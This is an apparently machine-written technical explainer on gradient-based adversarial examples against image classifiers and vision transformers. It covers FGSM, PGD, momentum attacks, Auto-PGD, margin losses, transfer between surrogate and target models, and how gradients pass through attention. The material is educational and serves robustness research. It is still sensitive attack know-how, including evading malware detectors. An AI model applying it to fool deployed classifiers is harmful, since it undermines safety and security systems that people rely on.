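# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on transformers: attention gradients, transfer between models, and black-box gradient estimates

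## What is an adversarial example, and what can an attacker of a transformer see?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, within a small, fixed limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most of the research concerns photographs. In the usual illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats, a network correctly labels a picture of a panda, then mislabels an altered copy that looks identical to a person. Attackers usually find the alteration by following a gradient, which measures how much each pixel affects the model's error. The method works on any network whose error changes smoothly with its input, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models and many image models.

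The name dates from December 2013, when *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported finding such a copy for every image tried, on every network studied. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), presented in 2013 and posted online later, used gradients to get malicious PDF files past malware detectors. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, credits the two groups with discovering adversarial examples independently. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the field back to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email would get it past a simple spam filter and leave it readable.

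Adversarial changes look like noise but do far more damage than random noise. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of the change therefore matters much more than its size, and an attacker needs a way to find the right direction.

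### Two gradients

A classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, computes a score for each possible class, and outputs the class with the highest score. Researchers measure how wrong the output is by converting the scores into probabilities and applying a loss function, usually cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. For a picture of a panda, the loss is about 0.1 if the model gives "panda" a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01.

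The loss depends on two sets of numbers, the input and the model's weights (the parameters that training adjusts). A gradient lists, for each number in one of those sets, how fast the loss would rise if that number went up by a tiny amount. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Lecture 11*, notes for a course on deep learning, set the two uses side by side. Training keeps the input $x$ and its correct label $y$ as they are and looks for weights $\theta$ that make the loss small:

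$$\min_{\theta}\ \text{loss}(\theta, x, y)$$

An attack leaves the weights alone and looks for a change $\delta$ to the input that makes the loss large, choosing from a set $\Delta$ of permitted changes:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \text{loss}(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to reduce the loss, while an attack uses the gradient with respect to the input to increase it. For a mid-sized image transformer, the weight gradient has about 86 million entries. The input gradient has one entry for each pixel value, or 150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Backpropagation computes both gradients by applying the chain rule backwards from the loss through each layer, so anyone who can train a model already has the software to attack it.

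The input gradient is reliable only for very small steps because the loss surface curves, but the attacker still has to turn it into a finite change. The simplest method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), changes every pixel value by the maximum allowed amount in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry.

### How much may the attacker change?

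The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$ (epsilon), limits how much the attacker can change the input. Without it the task would be trivial, since the attacker could swap the panda for a photograph of a bus. The budget must be stated together with a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change.

The most common choice is the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Digital images usually store each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so one step becomes 1/255. A budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change every value in the image at once by up to 8 steps, and 16/255 allows 16 steps, about 6% of the range. Much smaller budgets can be enough. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the output of GoogLeNet, a convolutional image classifier, with a perturbation the size of the smallest bit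 in an 8-bit image.

The l2 norm measures a change by its Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. An attacker can spread an l2 change across many values or concentrate it in a few. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images with 3,072 pixel values each, the usual l2 limit of 0.5 and an l-infinity limit of 8/255 each allow changes that the other forbids. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an l2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 limit. Changing a single value by half its range stays within the l2 limit but exceeds the l-infinity limit.

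The limits on how much an attacker may change an image are mostly set by convention. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of models that resist attack, took its limits from earlier work, on the reasoning that a change within them should never alter the true label. It uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, the standard collection of larger photographs. Studies of transfer, where an example made on one model fools another, tend to allow larger changes. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes 16/255 as common practice and uses it on ImageNet-style images. That is four times the RobustBench limit for the same kind of picture, so success rates from the two literatures cannot be compared directly.

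Some researchers think even the smaller figure is too large. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls 8/255 on CIFAR-10 unrealistically strong because simple detection algorithms caught nearly all of the resulting images. It also reports that gradient-based attacks appear to become even easier to detect at higher resolutions. This is a fair objection to treating benchmark scores as forecasts of real attacks, but it is weakened by detectors' poor record against attackers who plan for them. NIST cites work by Carlini and Wagner that got around ten detection methods.

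### Counting successes

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder. Szegedy and colleagues ran the targeted kind, and in one demonstration made AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, label a whole column of unrelated photographs "ostrich". They also posed the problem the other way round from most later work. They looked for the smallest l2 change that would reach the chosen label, whereas the maximisation above fixes the budget first and does as much harm as it can inside it. (Readers of older security papers should know that "targeted" can have another meaning there. Biggio and Roli use it for an attack aimed at particular samples or users, whatever wrong label results.)

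Reports of results often give the attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial examples that the tested model misclassifies, and robust accuracy, which is the share of attacked inputs that the model still classifies correctly. The two often don't add up to 100%, because their denominators can differ. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly and an attack breaks 600 of those. Robust accuracy is 300 out of 1,000, or 30%. The attack success rate is 67% if the researchers attacked only the 900 images that the model had classified correctly, and 70% if they counted all 1,000, including the 100 that the model already got wrong, as attack attempts.

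Robust accuracy should count an input as safe only if no permitted change would fool the model. Checking this exactly is infeasible for large networks, so researchers run attacks and count the inputs that survive. Croce and colleagues stress that the result is an upper bound, since a better attack might break more. Their standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, including one that uses no gradients, and tries each only on the images that withstood the earlier ones. In 2021 the top model in their CIFAR-10 ranking classified 92.23% of clean images correctly and 66.58% under AutoAttack, and the best attack on record lowered the second figure only to 66.56%. A badly tuned attack can give a bound that is far too high, so the trust a high robust accuracy deserves depends on the attack used to measure it.

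### An image inside a vision transformer

Transformers began as language models and process sequences of tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted the design to images with as few changes as possible. Most attacks on image transformers start from the resulting model, the vision transformer (ViT).

The model cuts the 224 by 224 image into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch holds 768 numbers, three colour values for each of its 256 pixels. The model multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix to get a token, a list of numbers that represents the patch from then on. It adds a second learned list to each token to mark the patch's position, because nothing else in the design records where the patch came from. It also places an extra token, the class token, at the front of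 the sequence. The class token collects the information the classifier needs and doesn't correspond to any part of the image.

The 197 tokens then pass through a stack of identical layers, 12 of them in ViT-Base. Each layer has an attention block, in which the tokens exchange information, followed by an MLP block, a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. A skip connection around each block adds the block's input to its output, so the block only computes a correction to its input. After the last layer, a classification head turns the class token into one score per class.

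Attention sets transformers apart. For each token, an attention block compares that token with every token in the sequence and converts the comparisons into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. It then mixes the tokens' content in those proportions. For example, a token for a patch of fur might give large weights to other patches of fur and very small weights to patches of sky. Every attention block in ViT-Base does this 12 times in parallel, each time with different attention weights, and combines the results. The model computes attention weights anew for each image, whereas its learned weights stay fixed after training. An attacker who changes the pixels therefore changes both the content that the block mixes and the proportions it uses.

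Attention also lets any patch in a ViT influence any other in the first layer. A convolutional network, the older standard design for images, combines each spot with its near neighbours, so information takes many layers to cross the picture. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that in trained ViTs, some of the parallel attention operations in the lowest layers already draw on most of the image, while others stay local.

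Every step in this chain has a derivative. Cutting the image into patches only rearranges numbers, and every later step is multiplication, addition or a smooth function. An attacker can therefore backpropagate from the loss through all 12 layers to each of the 150,528 pixel values.

### What the attacker can see

It can run only if the attacker has the model. Attackers vary widely in how much access they have, and researchers sort them into four levels.

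The attacker with the most access has the model's weights and architecture and can mount a white-box attack. This attacker can compute the input gradient exactly and inspect the attention weights and every token at every layer. NIST gives worst-case testing as the main reason to study this attacker, but such access is not unusual. Dosovitskiy and colleagues, for example, put their code and pre-trained models online, where anyone can download them.

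An attacker with less access can only submit queries, as a customer of a hosted service does, and see the scores that come back, but not the attention weights or the gradient. A score-based attack uses these scores to estimate the gradient. If a small change to the image lowers the score for "panda", the attacker learns something about the slope in that direction, and can combine enough of these results into an estimate.

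A more restrictive service returns only the top label. The attacker then sees no effect from most small changes, because the label stays "panda" until the image crosses the boundary into another class. A decision-based attack has to find that boundary and move along it.

The last kind of attacker cannot query the target model at all and must rely on transfer. They make the adversarial example on a surrogate model, whose gradients they can compute, and hope that it also fools the target. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues used a surrogate trained on data similar to the target's training data, preferably with labels obtained from the target. Getting those labels requires queries, so in practice these levels of access overlap.

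Researchers group the lower three levels together as black-box attacks. Biggio and Roli object to the claim, sometimes made about these attacks, that the attacker knows nothing. Someone who attacks an image classifier knows that it takes pixels and roughly what it sorts them into, and can guess what sort of pictures it was trained on. If the classifier is a transformer, the attacker can guess more. A company may well have built it by fine-tuning a public ViT, and an attacker who suspects this can download the same model and use it as the surrogate. NIST uses the term gray-box for such in-between cases, where the attacker knows, for instance, the architecture but not the parameters.

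## How is a gradient turned into an adversarial example?

The simplest way to turn the input gradient into a finite change is to treat the slope of the loss as constant across the whole perturbation budget. Write $L(x)$ for the loss, with the weights and the correct label fixed, and $g$ for its gradient at the original image $x$. A change $\delta$ then gives

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

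Each term in the sum involves a single pixel value, and an l-infinity budget limits each value separately. The attacker can therefore maximise the terms one by one. Where $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is $+\epsilon$, and where it is negative, $-\epsilon$. In one line,

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(g)$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues shifts each input coordinate up or down by $\epsilon$, according to the sign of its gradient $g_i$. This raises the approximate loss by $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, the largest increase possible within the budget, and requires one run of backpropagation.

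The sign method can ignore the size of each gradient entry because the budget limits each pixel value separately, so moving one value less doesn't allow another to move more. Suppose two pixel values have gradient entries of 10 and 1. A change in proportion to the gradient moves the first by $\epsilon$ and the second by $0.1\epsilon$, for a gain of $10.1\epsilon$. The sign method moves both by $\epsilon$ and gains $11\epsilon$. Under an l2 budget, all the pixel values share one total, so the best single step is proportional to the gradient.

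For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired wrong label and subtracts the sign of its gradient, which makes that label more likely.

### Why tiny changes add up

Consider the simplest possible model, a score that is a weighted sum of 150,528 pixel values, where every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, changing one pixel value moves the score by at most 0.00003. If the attacker matches the sign of every change to the sign of its weight, all the contributions add up:

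$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 4.7$$

If the signs are random instead, about half the changes push the score up and half push it down. They cancel on average, and what remains has a standard deviation that grows only with the square root of the number of pixel values:

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.012$$

The aligned change affects the score 388 times as much as the random one, although both alter every pixel value by the same amount. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a panda, a score of 4 means a 98% probability. The aligned change cuts that to about 33%, while the random one leaves it at 98%.

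Goodfellow and colleagues used this arithmetic to argue that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Extreme nonlinearity had been the earlier suspect. FGSM finds the exact worst case for logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability. Their logistic regression model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% under FGSM with a budget of 0.25.

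The example keeps the weights the same size for every image size, which exaggerates the effect of image size in real networks. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, before training, the sum of the absolute gradient entries grows with the square root of the number of inputs. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so by this result a fixed budget would do 7 times as much first-order damage.

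Researchers disagree about how linear trained networks are. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the space of possible images into regions and compute a different linear function in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the FGSM direction crosses significantly more of these regions than a random direction does, and takes this to refute the linear explanation. But a line with many small kinks can still be nearly straight overall. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) followed the target class's score along the straight path from an image to an adversarial example made with their own attack, and found that the score's correlation with a straight line was above 0.9. The linear approximation seems good enough to find a harmful direction, but it is unreliable for deciding how far to move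 the image in that direction.

### Taking many small steps

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and then moves to the edge of the budget even if the gradient changes along the way. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) observed this limitation on Inception v3, a convolutional image classifier, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. A budget of 2/255 was enough for FGSM to halve the model's accuracy, but raising the budget as high as 32/255 lowered accuracy hardly any further.

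Their remedy was to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla L(x_t))\big), \qquad x_0 = x$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and clipping moves any pixel value outside the budget or the valid range of 0 to 255 to the nearest permitted value. Kurakin and colleagues called this the basic iterative method (BIM), though later authors often call it iterated FGSM, or I-FGSM. A pixel value can now reverse direction if its gradient entry changes sign between steps. Kurakin and colleagues used 20 steps of 1/255 for a budget of 16/255, so each pixel value could reach the edge of the budget in 16 steps, leaving four more.

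A targeted version of the attack pushes the image toward the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. ImageNet has many near-duplicate classes, so an untargeted attack may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another. The least likely class is usually very different from the true one, such as an aeroplane for a picture of a dog.

I-FGSM always starts from the original image, so it always climbs the same slope and may stop at a minor peak of the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, starts from a random point within the budget:

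$$x_0 = x + \text{random noise}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla L(x_t))\big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ replaces a point outside the permitted set with the nearest point inside it, which for an l-infinity budget is the same clipping as before. The attacker can repeat the run from many starting points and keep the best result. (The name says "descent" because the method descends on the negative of the loss.)

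The step size also changes. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) explains that I-FGSM is often run for $T$ steps with $\alpha = \epsilon/T$, so the perturbation can't exceed the budget, whereas PGD's step size can be set freely. Larger steps help PGD because its random start may put a pixel value at the wrong edge of the allowed range, $2\epsilon$ from where it should be. Ten steps of $\epsilon/10$ cover only half that distance, while ten steps of $\epsilon/4$ are enough to cross it.

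Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart, but the loss at those peaks was almost the same, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find much higher peaks, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. The experiment supports this for small images and the loss they used, but it cannot rule out a much higher peak that gradient steps seldom reach.

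Taking several steps instead of one also makes the attack much stronger on transformers. On ImageNet, with a budget of about 16/255, *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) reports a robust accuracy for ViT-Base of 23.1% under single-step FGSM and 0% under multi-step PGD.

### Momentum, and why more steps can hurt transfer

Iterated attacks are much weaker when the attacker has to rely on transfer from a surrogate. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, traced the trouble to the erratic path of I-FGSM, whose direction can change sharply from one step to the next. Their method, MI-FGSM (also called MIM), keeps a running total of past gradients and follows the sign of the total:

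$$m_{t+1} = \mu\, m_t + \frac{\nabla L(x_t)}{\lVert \nabla L(x_t) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(m_{t+1})$$

The total $m$ starts at zero. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute entries keeps one unusually large gradient from dominating the total. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the previous total to keep at each step. The method reduces to I-FGSM when $\mu = 0$ and weights all past gradients equally when $\mu = 1$. Dong and colleagues found that transfer peaked at $\mu = 1$.

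Suppose that over three steps one pixel value has normalised gradient entries of 3, 2 and −1, in arbitrary units. I-FGSM moves the value up, up and down, so it ends one step above where it began. MI-FGSM uses the running totals, which are 3, 5 and 4, so it moves the value up three times.

Wang and colleagues compared the three methods in their 2026 benchmark. They made untargeted examples on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, using ten steps for each of the two iterated attacks. They then tested the examples on other models, including VGG-16, which is also convolutional, and the transformers ViT and Swin.

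| Attack success rate | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% |

Going from one step to ten doubles the success rate on ResNet-50 but lowers it on every other model. Adding momentum raises the rates on those other models above their one-step levels, though 14.5% on ViT is still poor. These rates count every misclassified image, including any that ViT would have got wrong without an attack, so the attack's real effect may be even smaller.

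Dong and colleagues explain the pattern as overfitting. They compare making an adversarial example to training a model, with the surrogate as the training data and transfer as performance on new data. Models trained on the same task tend to have similar boundaries between classes, but each also has small regions where it makes errors of its own. An attack that keeps increasing the surrogate's loss often ends in one of these regions, where other models still classify the input correctly.

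Other experiments found similar results. Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024), in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, varied the number of steps from 1 to 20, using VGG-16 as the surrogate and a mixture of convolutional networks and transformers as targets. I-FGSM transferred worse as the steps increased. Its average success rate was 36.1% at the usual ten steps and 51.6% at its best setting. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information* (2024) reports that gradients from early in the run, close to the clean image, transfer better than later ones. In malware detection, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, attacked a random forest (a collection of decision trees) through a neural-network surrogate. FGSM had a higher success rate than ten-step PGD at all eight budgets they tried, peaking at 52.9% compared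 with 45.2% for PGD. But their surrogate was a rough copy, with an accuracy of 74% compared with the target's 88%, so optimising precisely on it was unlikely to help.

Iterated examples might instead transfer badly just because their changes are smaller. FGSM pushes nearly every pixel value to the edge of the budget, while an iterated attack leaves some inside it because later steps move them back. At the same l-infinity budget, the iterated change is therefore smaller in Euclidean distance. Alevcan and colleagues measured an average difference of 21%, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that momentum may help partly by making the change larger.

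Size is probably not the only explanation, because extra steps improve transfer when the attacker uses several surrogates at once. Dong and colleagues attacked three models together and tested the examples on a held-out model, Inception v3. FGSM fooled it 45.7% of the time, I-FGSM 72.1% and MI-FGSM 87.9%. Overfitting predicts this result, because an error that three models share is less likely to be a quirk of one of them.

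Momentum reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) reports that MI-FGSM transfers worse after enough steps on models that combine sound and video, and *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) warns that accumulating gradients for too long does harm. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that one attack, VMI-FGSM, kept improving up to 20 steps. It corrects each gradient using the gradients at random nearby points, which smooths out local detail in the surrogate's loss. More steps seem to hurt transfer only when the attack follows that detail too closely.

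### Automatic step sizes

An attacker with access to the target model doesn't need the example to transfer, but still has to choose a step size. If the steps are too large, the attack jumps back and forth over a peak in the loss, and if they are too small, it settles on the nearest peak. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at each of seven fixed step sizes, and the loss always levelled off below the value their own method reached.

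That method, Auto-PGD or APGD, asks the user only for the number of steps. It starts with a step size of $2\epsilon$, wide enough to cross the whole budget, and mixes each new step with the previous one:

$$z_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha_t \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla L(x_t))\big)$$

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + 0.75\,(z_{t+1} - x_t) + 0.25\,(x_t - x_{t-1})\big)$$

At fixed checkpoints, the algorithm decides whether to halve the step size. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The algorithm halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size did not change at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search restarts from the best point found so far. It therefore explores the whole permitted region early on and refines the best candidate later.

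### Changing what the attack maximises

All the attacks so far usually climb the cross-entropy loss, which works badly on very confident models. If $z_i$ is the score for class $i$, $p_i$ its probability and $y$ the correct class, the gradient is

$$\nabla L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla z_i$$

When the model is almost certain of the right answer, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so the whole expression is close to zero. A sign-based attack can still use tiny entries because it ignores their size, but if the computer rounds an entry to exactly zero, the attack leaves that pixel value unchanged. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model on which almost every entry was rounded to zero. Dividing all the model's scores by a constant changed none of its classifications and made PGD far more effective.

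Carlini and Wagner had already found a better objective in 2016, while working on a different problem. They wanted the smallest change that would produce a chosen label $t$, so they minimised the size of the change and a measure of failure together:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\Big)$$

The function $f$ measures how far label $t$ trails the highest-scoring other label. Once $t$ leads by $\kappa$, $f$ stops falling, and the attack can improve only by shrinking the change to the input. With $\kappa$ at zero, the adversarial example lies just across the boundary between classes, and a larger $\kappa$ gives a more confident misclassification.

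The constant $c$ balances the two terms. If it is too small, the image never leaves its class, and if it is too large, the size of the change has almost no effect on the search. No value of $c$ works well with cross-entropy and similar objectives. For one of them, the average gradient was about one millionth near the original image and about one half near the adversarial example, so a constant large enough to start the search was far too large by the end. Raw scores change much more steadily between those two points. Among the seven objectives that Carlini and Wagner compared, the worst needed changes about three times as large as the best.

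Clipping pixel values to keep them between 0 and 1 can disrupt optimisers that use momentum, so they wrote the altered image as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$, which stays in that range for any $w$, and searched over $w$. The changes they found were so small that rounding pixel values to multiples of 1/255 could undo them, and they sometimes had to repair the rounded image one pixel value at a time. The attack is also slow. In their comparison of objectives, they tried 20 values of $c$ with 10,000 optimisation steps each, or 200,000 gradient computations for one image, while FGSM needs one.

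An attacker with a fixed budget can use the same idea with little compute by running PGD or APGD on the untargeted margin, $\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$. This margin depends on the scale of the scores, so Croce and Hein divided it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 12 and the next two score 9 and 6, the margin is −3 and the ratio is −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 changes the margin to −300 but does not change the ratio. AutoAttack includes APGD twice, once with cross-entropy and once with a targeted version of this ratio.

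The choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule. Across 43 models trained to resist attack, the best fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. Switching to APGD lowered that to 54.00%, while keeping PGD and switching to the margin loss lowered it to 50.42%. APGD with the ratio loss lowered it to 48.53%.

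## How does the gradient travel back through an attention block?

Each token in a transformer affects both the values that an attention block mixes and the weights it uses to mix them, so the gradient flows back to the token along two paths. One of these paths is often so weak that an attack hardly uses it.

### The attention formula

Let $Z$ be the matrix of tokens that enters the block, with one row per token. In ViT-Base it has 197 rows of 768 numbers. Each of the block's parallel attention operations, called heads, multiplies $Z$ by three learned matrices:

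$$Q = ZW^Q, \qquad K = ZW^K, \qquad V = ZW^V$$

The rows of these products are the tokens' queries, keys and values. Token $i$'s query and token $j$'s key set how much $i$ takes from $j$, and token $j$'s value is the content that $i$ takes. The head computes the dot product of each query with each key and divides it by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a query (64 in ViT-Base). The result is a score $s_{ij}$ for every pair of tokens. A function called softmax then turns each token's scores into attention weights:

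$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In matrix form, the whole head is

$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad Z' = AV$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps long queries and keys from producing extreme scores. If their entries are independent with a variance of 1, a dot product of 64 terms has a standard deviation of 8. Two scores that differ by 8 give weights of 0.9997 and 0.0003, so without the division most tokens would put nearly all their attention weight on a single other token. Trained models can still produce such extreme weights, because training can make the entries of $W^Q$ and $W^K$ large.

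### Two paths back

The output $Z'$ is the product of $A$ and $V$, and both depend on $Z$. For a small change in the tokens, the product rule gives

$$dZ' = A\,dV + dA\,V$$

In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) split the gradient this way and discarded the $dA\,V$ term to improve their attack's transfer.

The term $A\,dV$ is the value path. It holds the attention weights fixed, so the head is a linear function of its input. If token $j$'s value changes, token $i$'s output changes by $a_{ij}$ times as much. The term $dA\,V$ is the attention-weight path, which holds the values fixed and changes the weights.

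Backpropagation follows both paths in reverse. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to token $i$'s output. Along the value path, token $j$'s value receives the sum of all the $g_i$, each multiplied by $a_{ij}$. Along the attention-weight path, the gradient first reaches the scores:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}} = a_{ij}\Big(g_i \cdot v_j - \sum_k a_{ik}\, g_i \cdot v_k\Big)$$

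The bracket subtracts the attention-weighted average of $g_i \cdot v$ from token $j$'s own $g_i \cdot v_j$. Suppose token $i$ puts 75% of its attention on patch A and 25% on patch B, and that $g_i \cdot v$ is 2 for A and 6 for B. The weighted average is 3, so the score gradients are $0.75 \times (2-3) = -0.75$ for A and $0.25 \times (6-3) = +0.75$ for B. An attacker who wants a higher loss would therefore move attention from A to B. If the two patches had the same value, both gradients would be zero, because moving attention between them would not change token $i$'s output.

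Each score is the product of a query and a key, so the path through the attention weights splits again into a query path and a key path. Do and Thai (2026) write the derivative of a head as the sum of a value part, a query part and a key part in *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers*. The query part affects only the attending token, while the key part can affect any token because changing one token's key changes its score with every query.

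### Why the attention-weight path can vanish

The score gradient above already contains the derivative of softmax. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement*, write that derivative out for a single row of attention weights:

$$\frac{\partial a_m}{\partial s_n} = \begin{cases} a_m(1-a_m) & \text{if } m = n \\ -a_m a_n & \text{if } m \neq n \end{cases}$$

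Raising one score raises that token's weight and lowers all the others, so the total stays at 1. The derivative of a weight $a_m$ with respect to its own score is largest at $a_m = 0.5$, where it is 0.25. It falls to 0.09 at a weight of 0.9 and to about 0.01 at 0.99. As one weight approaches 1, all the others approach 0, and every entry of the softmax derivative contains a factor close to zero. The softmax is then saturated, which means that a small change in the scores has almost no effect on the weights, and almost no gradient passes back through them.

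Spreading attention evenly also makes the derivative small. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov et al., 2025) studies the largest factor by which softmax can stretch a small change in the scores. This factor peaks at 1/2, when two tokens share all the attention equally. It falls to zero when one token gets all the attention, and to $1/N$ when $N$ tokens share it equally, or about 0.005 for the 197 tokens of ViT-Base. Evenly spread attention hinders an attacker less than saturation does, though, because the small effects on 197 weights can add up.

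### A two-token example

Take two tokens that are single numbers, $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, and set all three projections to 1, so that each token is its own query, key and value. With $d = 1$, token 1's scores are

$$s_{11} = z_1 z_1 = 1, \qquad s_{12} = z_1 z_2 = 0$$

Softmax turns these into weights of 0.731 and 0.269. Token 1's output is $0.731 \times 1 + 0.269 \times 0 = 0.731$.

On the value path, the derivatives of this output are just the weights, 0.731 for $z_1$ and 0.269 for $z_2$.

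For the attention-weight path, the values are held fixed. Since $z_2 = 0$, the output then equals the weight $a_{11}$, whose derivative with respect to the score $s_{11}$ is $0.731 \times 0.269 = 0.197$. Because $s_{11} = z_1^2$, raising $z_1$ raises $s_{11}$ at a rate of 2, with 1 coming through the query and 1 through the key. The path therefore adds $2 \times 0.197 = 0.393$ (after rounding) to the derivative for $z_1$. Raising $z_2$ raises the competing score $s_{12}$ at a rate of 1, which lowers $a_{11}$ and contributes $-0.197$ to the derivative for $z_2$.

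Multiplying the scores by 10, as larger query and key matrices could do, changes the picture:

| Derivative of token 1's output | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_1$, scores × 10 | $z_2$, scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value path | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |
| Attention-weight path | +0.393 | −0.197 | +0.0009 | −0.0005 |
| Total | 1.124 | 0.072 | 1.0009 | −0.0004 |

With the original scores, ignoring the attention-weight path would cause a large error. If $z_1$ rises from 1 to 1.1, the output rises by 0.116. The full gradient predicts 0.112, while the value path alone predicts 0.073. For $z_2$ the two paths nearly cancel, because a larger $z_2$ raises the output through the value path but takes attention away from the larger $z_1$.

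In the example, a small change in $z_1$ shrinks to 73% of its size on the way to the output through the value path alone, but grows to 112% when the attention weights can also change. This effect is central to Do and Thai's theory. They derived a test for whether any direction of change in a token behaves this way, and confirmed its predictions by making small changes to tokens inside four transformer models. Their calculation directly found directions in which the value path strongly shrank a change but the full head enlarged it, which random search often failed to find.

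After the tenfold increase, token 1's attention weight on itself is 99.995%. The scores now respond ten times as strongly to the tokens, but the softmax derivative has fallen by a factor of more than 4,000, so the attention-weight path contributes less than a thousandth of the derivative for $z_1$. For $z_2$, which receives almost no weight from token 1, the attention-weight path still contributes more than the value path, but both contributions are tiny.

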